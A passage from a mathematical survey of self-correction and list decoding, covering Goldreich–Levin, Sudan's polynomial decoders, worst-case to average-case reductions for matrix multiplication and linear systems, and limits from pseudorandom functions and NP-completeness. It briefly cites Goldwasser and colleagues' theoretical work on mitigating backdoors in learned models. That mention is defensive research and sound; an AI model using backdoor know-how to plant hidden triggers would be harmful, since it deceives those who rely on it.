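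But a reliable majority at 60% agreement takes hundreds of votes, and guessing hundreds of separate bits would mean trying far too many combinations. The algorithm instead guesses a few bits and derives the rest. The version below roughly follows Trevisan's presentation, with numbers for 60% agreement. It adds inputs bit by bit modulo 2.

1. Pick ten random inputs r₁, …, r₁₀ and add up every non-empty subset of them, which gives 1,023 sums.
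2. Guess the ten bits Lₐ(r₁), …, Lₐ(r₁₀). Because Lₐ is linear, these guesses fix its value at every sum. If the guesses for r₁ and r₃ are 1 and 0, for example, the value at r₁ + r₃ is 1.
3. For any input z, compute P(z + s) plus the guessed value at s, for each of the 1,023 sums s. Let G(z) be the majority of the results.
4. Find bit i of a by applying the ordinary corrector for linear functions to G, at the input whose only 1 is in position i.
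5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 1,024 possible guesses, and list the resulting strings.

One of the 1,024 guesses is right for Lₐ, and with that guess each vote in step 3 is right with probability 60%. The votes are not fully independent, because they all come from the same ten inputs. But any two of the sums are independent and uniformly random, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of a wrong majority is at most 0.24/(1,023 × 0.1²), or about 2.3%.

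That figure is an average over the choice of the ten inputs. By Markov's inequality, there is at most a 19% chance that the chosen inputs make G wrong on more than an eighth of all inputs. Otherwise, each round of step 4 fails with probability at most 25%, and 74 rounds per bit bring the chance of any wrong bit in a 100-bit string below 1%. A run therefore lists Lₐ with probability at least 80%.

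The argument applies to every parity that agrees with P on 60% of inputs, since some guess is right for each. There are at most 25 such parities, and five runs find all of them with probability above 99%. The calls to P don't depend on the guesses, so the same calls can be used for all 1,024 guesses. A run on 100-bit inputs needs about 7.6 million calls.

Most of the 1,024 strings may be spurious. Measuring each candidate's agreement with P on random inputs removes the poor ones, but a measurement on a sample can't separate 60% from 59.9% cheaply. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) therefore states the guarantee in two parts: the list includes every coefficient of size at least θ and nothing smaller than θ/2. With θ = 0.2, that means every parity with 60% agreement and none between 45% and 55%. (A parity that agrees on only 40% of inputs counts too, because reversing its output gives 60%.)

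Another version uses a tree search over the parities. It splits them into those that select the first bit and those that don't, and uses random calls to estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each group. It discards any group whose sum is below 0.04, splits the rest by the second bit, and so on. By Parseval's identity, at most 25 groups can reach that threshold at any level. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) applies this search to the activations of trained neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues use Goldreich–Levin in one of their defences against backdoors.

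### Choosing from the list

List decoding lowers the accuracy a model needs (for parities, from above 75% to anything above 50%), but it also requires a way to recognise the true function among the candidates. The model can't provide one, because every candidate fits its answers about equally well and the true function need not fit best.

A few labelled samples, meaning random inputs with known correct answers, are enough to pick the true parity from the list. A wrong parity disagrees with the true one on half of all inputs, so it matches all m labelled samples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With 25 candidates and 12 samples, the chance that any wrong candidate matches all of them is at most 24/4,096, or about 0.6%. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the true parity still matches about 90% of them, while the others match about 50%. Around 100 samples are then enough to identify the true parity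 with 99% confidence.

Someone who can obtain the answer to any chosen question needs even fewer. Averaged over all inputs, half of all pairs of candidates disagree, so some input splits 25 candidates at least as evenly as 15 to 10. The first question therefore leaves at most 15 candidates. Repeating the argument leaves at most 9, then 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so seven well-chosen questions are always enough. This is worthwhile only when there are many inputs to answer, because someone with a slow but exact method and a single input can just run the method on it.

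Labelled samples can also replace the model altogether. With about 107 correctly labelled random inputs, Gaussian elimination recovers a 100-bit parity with 99% probability, so here the model saves only about 95 labels. It saves far more when labels are noisy and inputs are long, because there is no publicly known fast way to learn a parity from noisy random samples alone.

Goldreich and Levin could check each candidate on the list directly, so they needed no labels. They started from a one-way permutation f, a one-to-one mapping of n-bit strings to n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a program receives f(x) and a random selection of bit positions, and correctly predicts the parity of those bits of x for 60% of selections. The algorithm uses these predictions to produce a list that includes x. An attacker then applies f to each candidate and keeps the one that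 gives f(x). So if f is hard to invert, no efficient program can predict the parity noticeably better than by guessing. Few functions allow such an easy check, though a verifier that checks a proof supplied with each answer could sometimes replace it.

Without labels or a checker, calls to the model can provide only the list of candidates. The list still determines the answer on any input where all the candidates agree. But for the majority of 15 bits, the 15 single-bit candidates all agree on only one input in 16,384.

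Side information may rule out some of the candidates on the list. Kumar and Ron-Zewi also note that if the errors are scattered at random, the list typically contains a single candidate, because random errors don't consistently match any one wrong function.

### Polynomials through mostly wrong points

Madhu Sudan's 1997 algorithm list-decodes polynomials in one variable, as Goldreich–Levin does parities. It extends the Berlekamp–Welch method, whose equations Q(tᵢ) = yᵢE(tᵢ) require the two-variable polynomial Q(t) − yE(t) to be zero at every data point (tᵢ, yᵢ). That polynomial can yield only one answer because it contains y only to the first power, so Sudan allows higher powers of y.

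Suppose we have a program's answers at 1,000 points on a line and want every polynomial of degree at most 10 that matches at least 142 of them. Let R(t, y) be a sum of terms tᵃyᵇ with a + 10b less than 142. There are 1,080 such terms, each with an unknown coefficient. Requiring R to be zero at every data point gives 1,000 linear equations, fewer than the number of unknowns, so some non-zero R satisfies them all.

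Suppose a polynomial p of degree at most 10 matches at least 142 answers. Substituting p(t) for y in R gives a polynomial in t alone, of degree below 142, with at least 142 zeros. Only the zero polynomial has that many, so y − p(t) must be a factor of R. Factoring R, which can be done quickly, therefore finds every such p. There are at most 14 of them because R contains no power of y above 14. The method works with up to 858 wrong answers out of 1,000, while the limit for a single guaranteed answer is 494.

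Venkatesan Guruswami and Sudan improved the method in 1999 by requiring R to have repeated zeros at the data points. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, give the agreement that each method needs. For a degree that is a hundredth of the number of points, and with many points, their formulas give these shares:

| Method | Share of answers that must be right |
|---|---|
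| Berlekamp–Welch (one answer) | just over 50% |
| Sudan, 1997 | about 14% |
| Guruswami and Sudan, 1999 | about 10% |
| Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | just over 1% |

At 1% the problem becomes meaningless, because some polynomial of the allowed degree passes through any 1% of the points, whatever the answers are. In March 2026, Kumar and Ron-Zewi still listed as a major open problem finding an efficient method that reaches this limit for explicitly chosen points. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues solved it that autumn, with AI assistance, for arithmetic modulo a prime and for some other fields. Their method's running time is polynomial in the size of the field, but the exponent depends on how close to the limit the decoder must work.

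The choice of field matters here. The 10% mark is the Johnson radius, and every code with the same minimum distance has short lists up to that radius. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) proves that for certain fields whose size is a power of a smaller prime, lists can become unmanageably long just beyond it.

### Local list decoding

A polynomial in many variables can have trillions of coefficients, so a decoder can't practically write out even one candidate. In *Pseudorandom Generators without the XOR Lemma*, Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan (2001) use local list decoding, in which the decoder returns a list of short programs instead. Each program computes one candidate polynomial at any requested input by calling the model.

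The natural approach is to draw a random line through the input x, run Sudan's algorithm on the model's answers along it, and evaluate each polynomial it finds at x. One of those values is probably right, but there is no way to tell which values at different inputs belong to the same polynomial. For example, the values might be 5, 2 and 9 at x, and 1, 7 and 3 at another input.

The decoder picks a random input z as a fixed reference point and gives each program an assumed value c for the true polynomial at z. To answer at x, the program runs Sudan's algorithm on the line through z and x and looks for the one polynomial on the resulting list that equals c at z. It returns that polynomial's value at x.

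A single value is enough because two different polynomials of degree d on a line agree at most at d points. Suppose the model is right on 10% of inputs, the degree is 10 and the field has about a million elements. Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan show that the list on each line has at most 80 polynomials, so the chance that a wrong polynomial also equals c at z is at most 80 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.08%. The chance that the true polynomial is missing from the list is about 0.004%.

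List decoding therefore turns a very inaccurate model into a program that, with the right c and for nearly every choice of z, is correct on at least 15/16 of all inputs. That is accurate enough for the ordinary self-corrector for polynomials, which makes the program correct on every input with high probability.

The value c is the "advice" that local list decoding needs. Because the model is right at z only 10% of the time, the decoder finds candidates for c by running Sudan's algorithm on another random line through z. It creates one program for each value the resulting polynomials take at z. Fewer than 20 polynomials can agree with the model on 10% of inputs, so the list is short after the decoder removes poor fits.

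One correct label at a random input is then almost always enough to choose the correct candidate from the list, since a wrong candidate matches that label with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Without the model, determining an arbitrary polynomial of this degree would take as many labels as it has coefficients.

Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan use list decoding to prove that problems are hard. They turn a problem that no small circuit solves on every input into one that somewhat smaller circuits cannot get right on noticeably more than half of inputs. If one of those smaller circuits did get the second problem right that often, some version of the decoder with the right advice built in would solve the first. The proof only requires that this version exist, so nobody has to supply the label that identifies it, but someone with an actual model does have to find it.

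The required accuracy can be very low. *A Fourier analytic approach to Reed Muller decoding* reports that the 2001 method works up to an error rate of 1 − √(2d/q) for polynomials of degree d over a field of q elements. For degree 10 and a field of about a million elements, the model needs to be right on only about 0.45% of inputs.

### What recent decoders achieve

The table of all values of a low-degree polynomial in several variables is a codeword of a Reed–Muller code. *Time and Space Efficient Deterministic List Decoding* (Cook and Moshkovitz, 2025) gives a decoder that recovers the full list of candidates from a corrupted table without randomness. For any fixed share of correct entries, however small, it handles a table of N entries in time N^(1+τ) and memory N^τ, for any constant τ > 0. Randomised decoders could already do this by running a local decoder on each entry, but removing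 the randomness by trying every random choice would take at least quadratic time.

Their decoder first builds, for each entry, an unordered set of the values that the candidate polynomials take there. Most of these sets are right, and the decoder corrects the wrong ones in stages, using the other sets on the same lines. It separates the candidates only at the end. The decoder has no chance of failure, but it must read the whole table, which means running the model on every possible input. The method therefore suits stored data or a small input space. Its output is still a list, from which the user has to choose.

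Self-correction tolerates far fewer errors for polynomials over bits than for polynomials over a large field. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ differs from the constant 0 on only 12.5% of inputs. In general, two different polynomials of degree d over bits may differ on as few as a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of inputs. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) studies such polynomials with outputs that may be real numbers. It shows how to correct error rates up to nearly half of 2⁻ᵈ with a single answer, and up to nearly 2⁻ᵈ with a list. At degree 3, list decoding reduces the accuracy needed only from about 94% to about 88%. At degree 1, the corresponding limits in *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) are 75% and 50%.

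When the error rate reaches the minimum distance, the list can be too long to be useful. For example, a program that always returns 0 agrees on 75% of inputs with every product of two different non-zero parities. These products are quadratic polynomials modulo 2, and with 20 input bits there are about 550 billion of them. No counterpart of Parseval's identity keeps the list short for quadratics.

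*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (Briët and Castro-Silva, 2025) therefore gives an algorithm that returns just one quadratic, whose agreement with the model is within any chosen margin of the best possible. For a fixed margin, the algorithm needs about n² log n calls to the model for n-bit inputs, close to the minimum of about n². It may return the wrong quadratic if that quadratic agrees with the model slightly more than the true one does.

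## Matrix multiplication from algorithms that rarely succeed

When a program is wrong on more than half of all inputs, a corrector for polynomials can only return a list of candidates. Matrix multiplication avoids this problem because checking a proposed product is much faster than computing one. A program that is right on 1% of inputs can be used to multiply any pair of matrices correctly, and the amount of computation this takes has fallen sharply since 2022.

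The entries of the matrices come from a finite field with q elements. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for n × n matrices. The fastest known methods, which build on a result that OpenAI published in October 2026, take about n^2.25 steps. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. The program's success rate α is the share of uniformly random pairs (A, B) for which it gets the whole product right, and T is its running time.

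### Why four calls are not enough

For matrices, the four-call split used to correct multiplication becomes, with R and S uniformly random,

AB = RS + (A − R)S + R(B − S) + (A − R)(B − S).

If α is 99%, a round is right with probability at least 96%. If α is 1%, the union bound gives no useful guarantee. If the four calls were independent, they would all be right about once in 100 million rounds, so enough repetition would eventually produce a correct round. But for some sets of good inputs, the four calls are never all right in the same round.

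Suppose the entries are numbers modulo 101, and the program returns the correct product when the top-left entry of A is 0 but returns a matrix of zeros otherwise. Its success rate is about 1%. If the top-left entry of A is 5, the top-left entries of R and A − R add up to 5, so they can't both be 0, and at least two of the four calls in every round return a matrix of zeros regardless of the true product. Splitting A into more parts doesn't help, because matrices with a 0 in that position always add up to another matrix with a 0 there. Asadi and colleagues give a version of this counterexample with a success rate of one half.

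This obstacle is easily avoided by changing the 5 to a 0, which gives a matrix that the program can handle. The difference between the two matrices has a single non-zero entry, so multiplying it by B takes only n multiplications. But usually nobody knows which inputs the program gets right.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check whether an n × n matrix D equals the product AB. His method multiplies a random vector w by B and then by A, and compares the result with Dw. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 3n² steps, which is 300 million for n = 10,000.

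A correct product always passes. If D is wrong, at least one row of D − AB is not all zeros, and that row's product with w is uniformly random, so it is zero with probability 1/q. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/q, and repeating the check with new random vectors makes that probability as small as needed.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Modulo 7, their product has rows (4, 6) and (3, 5). Suppose a program returns a matrix D that has 4 instead of 5 in the last position. With w = (1, 2), A(Bw) is (2, 6) but Dw is (2, 4), so the check rejects D. It misses the error only when the second entry of w is 0, which happens one time in seven. Ten independent checks would all miss it with probability 7⁻¹⁰, or about 3.5 in a billion.

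With this check, a corrector can keep trying until one candidate passes, so it doesn't need to be right in most rounds. The four-call split works for any success rate above 75%, while a majority vote needs more than 87.5%. At α = 76%, a round is right with probability at least 4%, so 25 rounds are enough on average. But the check doesn't help the split in the counterexample above, because no round there is right.

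### From hidden subspaces to blocks

Asadi and colleagues made the first reduction that works at very low success rates. It relies on additive combinatorics, the study of what happens when elements of a set are added together. Under Bogolyubov's lemma, if any set contains a share α of all strings of bits, the sums of four of its members include every string that satisfies a certain list of at most 1/α² linear conditions, each requiring some fixed selection of the bits to add up to 0 modulo 2. If the matrices in the counterexample had bits as entries, the only condition would be that the top-left entry is 0.

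Suppose the entries are bits, A is fixed, and the program correctly multiplies A by a fraction α of all possible matrices. If B satisfies the conditions, the corrector can write it as a sum of four random matrices, and the program is right on all four with probability at least α⁵. At α = 1%, this bound is one in 10 billion, but the corrector can use Freivalds' check to identify a successful attempt.

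If B doesn't satisfy the conditions, the corrector adds a random matrix of low rank to it and tries again. The columns of a rank-k matrix are all combinations of k columns, so the corrector can multiply A by the added matrix directly in about kn² steps and subtract the result. Meeting k conditions by luck takes around 2ᵏ attempts, and with Bogolyubov's lemma there can be 10,000 conditions at α = 1%. Asadi and colleagues therefore use a much stronger lemma by Tom Sanders, in which the number of conditions grows only as the fourth power of log(1/α). For small fields, their total running time still contains a factor that is exponential in the fifth power of log(1/α). This factor is constant for any fixed α, so the reduction shows that multiplying 1% of random pairs is essentially as hard as multiplying all of them, but the constant is too large for the reduction to be of practical use in repairing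 a program.

*Hardness Self-Amplification* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2023) replaced the additive combinatorics with a simple observation about blocks. If we cut A into k horizontal strips and B into k vertical strips, then AB contains the product of the i-th strip of A and the i-th strip of B for each i. For random A and B, these k products are independent multiplication problems, and a correct AB solves all of them.

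A program that solved each small problem independently with probability 99% would get 459 of them all right less than 1% of the time. The direct product theorem, a standard tool of complexity theory, extends this reasoning to errors that are not independent. It implies that a program with α = 1% on the large problem can be used to solve the small one on 99% of inputs. The corrector places the strips it wants to multiply at a random position among k − 1 pairs of random strips, calls the program, and checks the relevant block of the answer. About 1/α attempts are enough.

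In the counterexample, the top-left entry now usually belongs to one of the random strips, so it is 0 about 1% of the time whatever the wanted strips contain. Once the corrector handles 99% of small problems, the four-call split extends it to all of them. To multiply two full matrices, the corrector must compute each of the k² blocks of the product separately, where k grows with log(1/α).

### Random walks by rank-one updates

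*Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, November 2026) removed the overhead of the blocks. Its corrector always calls the program on full matrices, and moves from one pair to the next by making small random changes whose effect on the product is quick to calculate.

The changes use rank-one matrices. For two vectors u and v, the matrix uvᵀ has the entry uᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. This matrix takes only 2n random numbers to describe, but adding it to A can change nearly every entry of A. The corrector starts from a uniformly random pair A₀, B₀ and works as follows.

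1. Set the running correction E to zero.
2. Call the program on the current pair A, B, and subtract E from its answer. The result is a candidate for A₀B₀.
3. Apply Freivalds' check to the candidate, and return it if it passes.
4. Otherwise, pick random vectors u, v, u′ and v′. Add to E the change in the product that the next step will cause, then replace A by A + uvᵀ and B by B + u′v′ᵀ, and go back to step 2.

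The change in the product is

(Au′)v′ᵀ + u(vᵀB) + (vᵀu′)uv′ᵀ.

Each term needs only products of a matrix with a vector, or of two vectors, so the whole update takes about n² steps. For the earlier matrices modulo 7, changing only A with u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) gives a new A with rows (4, 3) and (2, 6). Its product with B has rows (4, 2) and (3, 4). The formula gives a change with rows (0, 3) and (0, 6), and subtracting this recovers the original product, with rows (4, 6) and (3, 5). A correct product anywhere on the walk therefore gives the correct product at its start.

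We still need to show that the walk soon reaches a pair on which the program is right. In the counterexample, each step adds u₁v₁ to the top-left entry of A. Unless u₁ is 0, which happens one time in 101, the new entry is uniformly random regardless of its previous value. The walk therefore reaches a good matrix about once every hundred steps.

The general proof applies the same reasoning to every weighted sum of the entries. One step makes any such sum uniformly random, except with probability at most 1/q. The program's successes may follow a far more complicated pattern, but Fourier analysis breaks any pattern into pieces that each depend on a single weighted sum, as it breaks a function on bits into parities. Averaging over one step shrinks every piece by a factor of at least q, except the constant piece, which is the overall success rate α. So after a few steps from almost any starting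 pair, the program's chance of being right is close to α.

Successive pairs are still related, but Couteau and colleagues show that this does little harm. From a random start, the probability that t calls in a row all fail is at most exp(−α(t − 1)/2). When α is 1%, 923 calls bring this probability below 1%. Independent random pairs would need only 459 calls, but there would be no quick way to compute the wanted product from theirs.

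The bound is an average over starting pairs, so it doesn't yet cover a particular A and B. To cover them, the corrector uses the four-call split one last time, writing AB in terms of four products of uniformly random matrices, and runs a separate walk from each. Each walk succeeds with probability at least 97%, so all four succeed with probability at least 88%, and a majority vote over repeated rounds raises that probability further. The split has to be applied to the solver built from these walks because it needs one that is nearly always right, and at low α it fails when applied directly to the program.

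For α = 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the paper's settings give 19 rounds, or at most about 70,000 calls to the program. Using Freivalds' check on each round's result instead of voting would reduce this to three rounds and about 11,000 calls. The total time is O((T + n²)/α). Any program needs about n² steps to write down its answer, so the overhead is a constant times 1/α.

The table compares the reductions for matrix multiplication. The last column sets every hidden constant to 1 and uses natural logarithms, so it shows only how the methods scale.

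| Reduction | Running time | Factor at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Four-call split with Freivalds' check | T/(4α − 3), for α above 3/4 | none |
| Asadi and colleagues, small fields | exp(log⁵(1/α)) × T | about 10⁹⁰⁰ |
| Asadi and colleagues, large fields | T/α⁴ | 100 million |
| Hirahara and Shimizu | log²(1/α) log log(1/α) × T/α | about 3,200 |
| Couteau and colleagues | T/α | 100 |

The contrapositive of the last line also limits how often a fast program can be right on random inputs. If no method can multiply every pair of matrices over a given field in fewer than about n^2.25 steps, then a program that takes n^2.1 steps can be right on at most about an n^−0.15 fraction of random pairs, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

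### Answers that are only partly right

A program might get 20% of the entries right in every product and never return an entirely correct one. Its success rate α is 0, and Freivalds' check rejects everything it produces. Couteau and colleagues show that such a program can still be repaired if it does better than guessing. A random guess is right on a share 1/q of the entries, so the program must be right on an average share of 1/q + γ, for some γ > 0.

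Since no single answer is right, the corrector has to collect votes for each entry of the product. Simple voting can fail if the program always gets the same entries right and the others wrong, or if it returns a particular wrong value for an entry more often than the right one.

To prevent the first, the corrector randomly shuffles the rows of A and the columns of B before each call and undoes the shuffle afterwards, which spreads the correct entries evenly over the product. To prevent the second, it multiplies each row of A and each column of B by a random non-zero number, then divides each entry of the answer by the numbers used for its row and column. This keeps correct entries correct and makes a wrong entry equally likely to be any of the q − 1 wrong values.

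Modulo 7, a program with 20% agreement then gives the right value for an entry 20% of the time and each of the six wrong values about 13.3% of the time. With enough votes, the most common value is the right one, even though 80% of the votes are wrong. The random walk is still necessary because shuffling and rescaling leave some properties of a matrix unchanged, and those might affect the program's accuracy. Subtracting the running correction E adds no errors, so every correct entry in an answer gives a correct vote.

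The number of calls grows as 1/γ², times a factor logarithmic in n and q. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices modulo 7 and 20% agreement, the paper's formula gives about 37,000 calls for a random pair. The four-call split then extends the result to every pair. Using the split first would add up four answers that are each 80% wrong, which would destroy the small advantage over guessing. Earlier reductions that worked this close to 1/q without unproven assumptions or outside advice needed a number of calls at least exponential in 1/γ.

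### When the matrix comes first

In online matrix-vector multiplication, a program first receives a matrix A and may preprocess it. Vectors v then arrive one at a time, and the program must return each product Av before it sees the next vector. Computer scientists use the presumed difficulty of one version of this problem to argue that many other problems with changing data have no fast solution.

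Taking a random walk for every vector would be too slow, since even one update of a matrix takes n² operations. Couteau and colleagues instead have the corrector take the walk in advance. It visits about 1/α matrices and has the program prepare for each one. For each matrix Aⱼ, it also picks a random vector s and stores Aⱼs. When a vector v arrives, the corrector queries the program for Aⱼ(v + s), then subtracts Aⱼs and the effect of the walk. Adding s makes the query uniformly random whatever v is. Each step of the walk adds a rank-one matrix, whose effect on v takes only about n operations to compute.

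The corrector also does part of Freivalds' check during preparation, when it picks a random vector r and stores rᵀA. It can then test a candidate c for Av in about 2n steps by comparing rᵀc with (rᵀA)v. If the original program takes time P to prepare and T per vector, the corrected one takes O((P + n²)/α) to prepare and O((T + n)/α) per vector. To handle every matrix A, the corrector prepares for both A + X and X, where X is a random matrix, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

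The guarantee is for vectors that don't depend on the corrector's random choices, such as a sequence fixed in advance. The theorem doesn't cover someone who chooses each vector after seeing earlier answers, since they might learn something about the random choices.

The walk does not help when the program works for only one matrix M, such as the discrete Fourier transform matrix, and its accuracy is averaged only over vectors. The corrector for linear functions still works when the program is right on more than 75% of vectors. At much lower accuracy, a classical corrector over a small field needs outside advice about the program to take fewer than about n² steps. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) gives a quantum corrector that needs no advice. For a fixed success rate and field, it takes about nT^(1/3) steps when T is between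 n and n^1.5. It has to run the program on many inputs in superposition, so ordinary black-box access is not enough.

### Linear systems

Solving a linear system means finding the vector x for which Mx = y, given an invertible matrix M and a vector y. Checking a solution is even easier than checking a product, because computing Mx takes n² steps and leaves no chance of error. To randomise y, the corrector picks a random vector z and asks for the solution with y + Mz on the right-hand side. It then subtracts z from the answer.

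The difficulty is randomizing M. Multiplying both M and y by a random invertible matrix R would make the matrix uniform and leave the solution unchanged. But with the fastest known methods, computing RM takes about n^2.25 steps, and the original system can be solved in that many steps too. Couteau and colleagues instead use R = I + uvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Computing RM then takes only about n² steps, and R is invertible unless 1 + vᵀu = 0. The corrector calls the program again after each such change and stops when a solution passes the check.

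This works for every right-hand side y, but only for almost every matrix M. Higher-rank changes make the exceptions rarer. If each change has rank k, the fraction of exceptional matrices is at most 64/(αq²ᵏ). When the entries are bits, k = 20 and α = 1%, this bound is about six matrices in a billion. On an exceptional matrix, the corrector may find no solution, but the check prevents it from returning a wrong one.

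The exceptions are unavoidable with this method. After t changes of rank one, the current matrix differs from M by a matrix of rank at most t, and few matrices are that close to M. For n = 1,000, t = 100 and entries modulo 3, fewer than one in 3^800,000 matrices are. A program that is wrong on exactly these matrices is almost perfectly accurate, but the corrector fails on M every time. An adversary who knows which system someone needs to solve could plant such errors.

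The four-call split removes the same weakness from matrix multiplication. It works because the product is a polynomial of degree 2 in the entries of A and B, but the solution of a linear system involves the inverse of M, which has no such low-degree formula. Couteau and colleagues consider the main open problem of their work to be finding a reduction that covers every matrix without unproven assumptions.

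Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's way of hiding M depends on the cryptographic assumption that "trapdoor matrices" exist. These look uniformly random to any efficient program, but their creator can multiply by them quickly. If they exist, the corrector can use one as R to hide M completely with little extra computation. The program can't distinguish the disguised system from a random one, so it can't fail selectively on M.

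## Functions that cannot be corrected this way

Every corrector so far relies on an equation that ties the function's value at one input to its values at others. Some functions satisfy no such equation, and for NP-complete problems there is good evidence that no usable equation exists.

### Functions without structure

Suppose someone chose f by tossing a fair coin for each input, and a model computes f correctly everywhere except at one input x. Let f′ be the function that differs from f only at x, so the model computes f′ perfectly. A corrector that only calls the model behaves the same way whether the correct function is f or f′, so for at least one of them its answer at x is wrong at least half the time. On 100-bit inputs, the model's error rate is below 10⁻³⁰, but this is still too high for correction because the minimum distance between the possible functions is a single input.

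Access to labelled samples does not make these functions correctable. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a random function with one-bit outputs and a procedure that receives k labelled random inputs, makes q calls to a model, and must produce a predictor for all inputs. Even if the model is perfect, the procedure can do no better than call it on inputs missing from the sample, store all the answers in a lookup table, and guess everywhere else. A learner without the model can fill a table of the same size from about 2(k + q) labelled samples, because on average at least half of those samples are distinct (as long as there are no more samples than possible inputs).

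For example, there are about a million 20-bit inputs. A procedure with 100,000 samples and 100,000 calls has 200,000 answers and guesses half of the others correctly, which makes it 59.5% accurate. A learner that draws 400,000 samples gets the answers for about 333,000 different inputs, so it is more accurate. For functions like this, a call to the model gives about as much information as one more labelled sample, so no backdoor mitigator can use far fewer samples and calls in total than the number of samples needed to learn from scratch.

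A function can have a short program and still be impossible to correct. Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute with the secret key, but no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish them from truly random functions, even if it chooses the inputs. Suppose an efficient corrector without the key worked for them. To test an unknown function, we could run the corrector on a random input x and answer its calls with the function's values, except at x, where we answer with a coin toss. If the function is pseudorandom, the corrector returns the true value at x at least two thirds of the time. If the function is truly random, the answers the corrector receives don't depend on that value, so it is right only half the time. This test would therefore distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

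Extending any function to a polynomial gives it structure, but the polynomial can be infeasible to compute. Every function f on n bits agrees with exactly one polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1. For the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Beaver and Feigenbaum observed that over a large enough field, the value of f at any input follows from n + 1 values of this polynomial at random points. But the model then has to compute the polynomial on field elements, not just f on bits. If f is random, a typical value of the polynomial combines all 2ⁿ values of f, so nobody could compute it for n = 100.

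### When choosing the questions doesn't help

A corrector can choose which inputs to query, while an ordinary learner receives random examples. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that this choice gives no advantage to procedures that must work under every distribution of inputs.

In agnostic learning, the labels may follow any function at all. The learner's task is to find a predictor whose error rate is at most a small margin above that of the best function in some fixed class, such as the parities. A membership query asks for the label of an input that the learner chooses. Michael Kearns and colleagues had conjectured in 1994 that such queries don't help here. Feldman's proof turns any learner that uses queries into one that doesn't:

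1. Draw a large labelled sample.
2. Run the original learner as if this sample contained every input that ever occurs. Draw its random examples from the sample, and answer queries about inputs in the sample with their labels.
3. Answer every other query with 1, whatever the true label is.
4. Return the predictor that the learner produces.

The invented answers do no harm, because the learner has to succeed under every distribution and every labelling, including the uniform distribution over this sample, which gives inputs outside the sample probability zero. Its predictor is therefore close to the best on the sample. If the sample is large enough, error rates on it are close to error rates under the true distribution. The required size depends on the VC dimension of the functions involved, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

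Calls to a perfect model are membership queries. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a method for cleaning up models that has to work under every distribution can't, in general, be faster than learning from random samples.

The theorem does not apply to Goldreich–Levin, as with other self-correctors, because its guarantee holds only for the uniform distribution. A million samples cover less than one in 10²⁴ of all 100-bit inputs, so Feldman's simulation would answer nearly all of the algorithm's calls with an invented 1.

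Feldman also proved that queries do help under the uniform distribution if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses a function of two strings, z and x, that returns π(z) + Lₐ(x) modulo 2, where π is pseudorandom and Lₐ is a parity. In random samples z practically never repeats, so π(z) acts as a new random bit each time and hides the parity. A learner with queries can keep π(z) constant by fixing z and varying only x. Goldreich–Levin then finds the string a even if many of the answers are wrong.

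To predict the function on new inputs, the learner also needs the key of π. Feldman therefore divides the inputs into many parts, each with its own key, and uses the parity in each part to encode the keys of all earlier parts. The learner decodes the last part it can, and can then predict the function on every earlier part. Noise can prevent the learner from decoding the later parts, but only if it also makes the original function a nearly useless predictor there.

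Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) show in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that if one-way functions don't exist, efficient learners can do almost as well as the best possible function using only random samples. This guarantee holds on average over the data sources that an efficient program might pick. It can't hold for every source, because some functions are so irregular that no efficient program even approximates them.

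### NP-complete problems

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A setting that works is a short certificate that the answer is "yes", so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A self-corrector for satisfiability would imply that random formulas are hard if any formulas are.

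In 1993, Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that a large class of such reductions is very unlikely to exist. These reductions are non-adaptive, meaning they choose all their queries before seeing any answers. The queries need not be uniformly distributed, but each query's distribution must be the same for all inputs of a given length.

The proof uses the reduction to construct something that seems impossible, a short way for a powerful but untrusted prover to convince a verifier that a formula x is unsatisfiable. The verifier runs the reduction on x many times with fresh randomness and sends all the queries, which are themselves formulas, to the prover. The prover must supply a satisfying assignment for every formula it declares satisfiable, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

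The verifier catches these lies by counting the formulas that the prover certifies as satisfiable. The distribution of the queries doesn't depend on x, so the expected share of satisfiable formulas among them is fixed for each input length, and the verifier knows it in advance. A prover that lies often will certify too few formulas. If x is satisfiable, the prover has to lie at least once in every run, because true answers alone would reveal that x is satisfiable.

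Suppose the reduction makes 10 queries and, after some internal repetition, practically never fails. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's formula then gives 9,000 runs. To allow for chance, the verifier accepts up to 600 fewer certificates than expected for each of the 10 query positions. A cheating prover needs at least 9,000 lies, so at least 900 of them fall in one position. It escapes detection only if that position contains at least 300 more satisfiable formulas than expected, which has a probability of at most about two in a billion.

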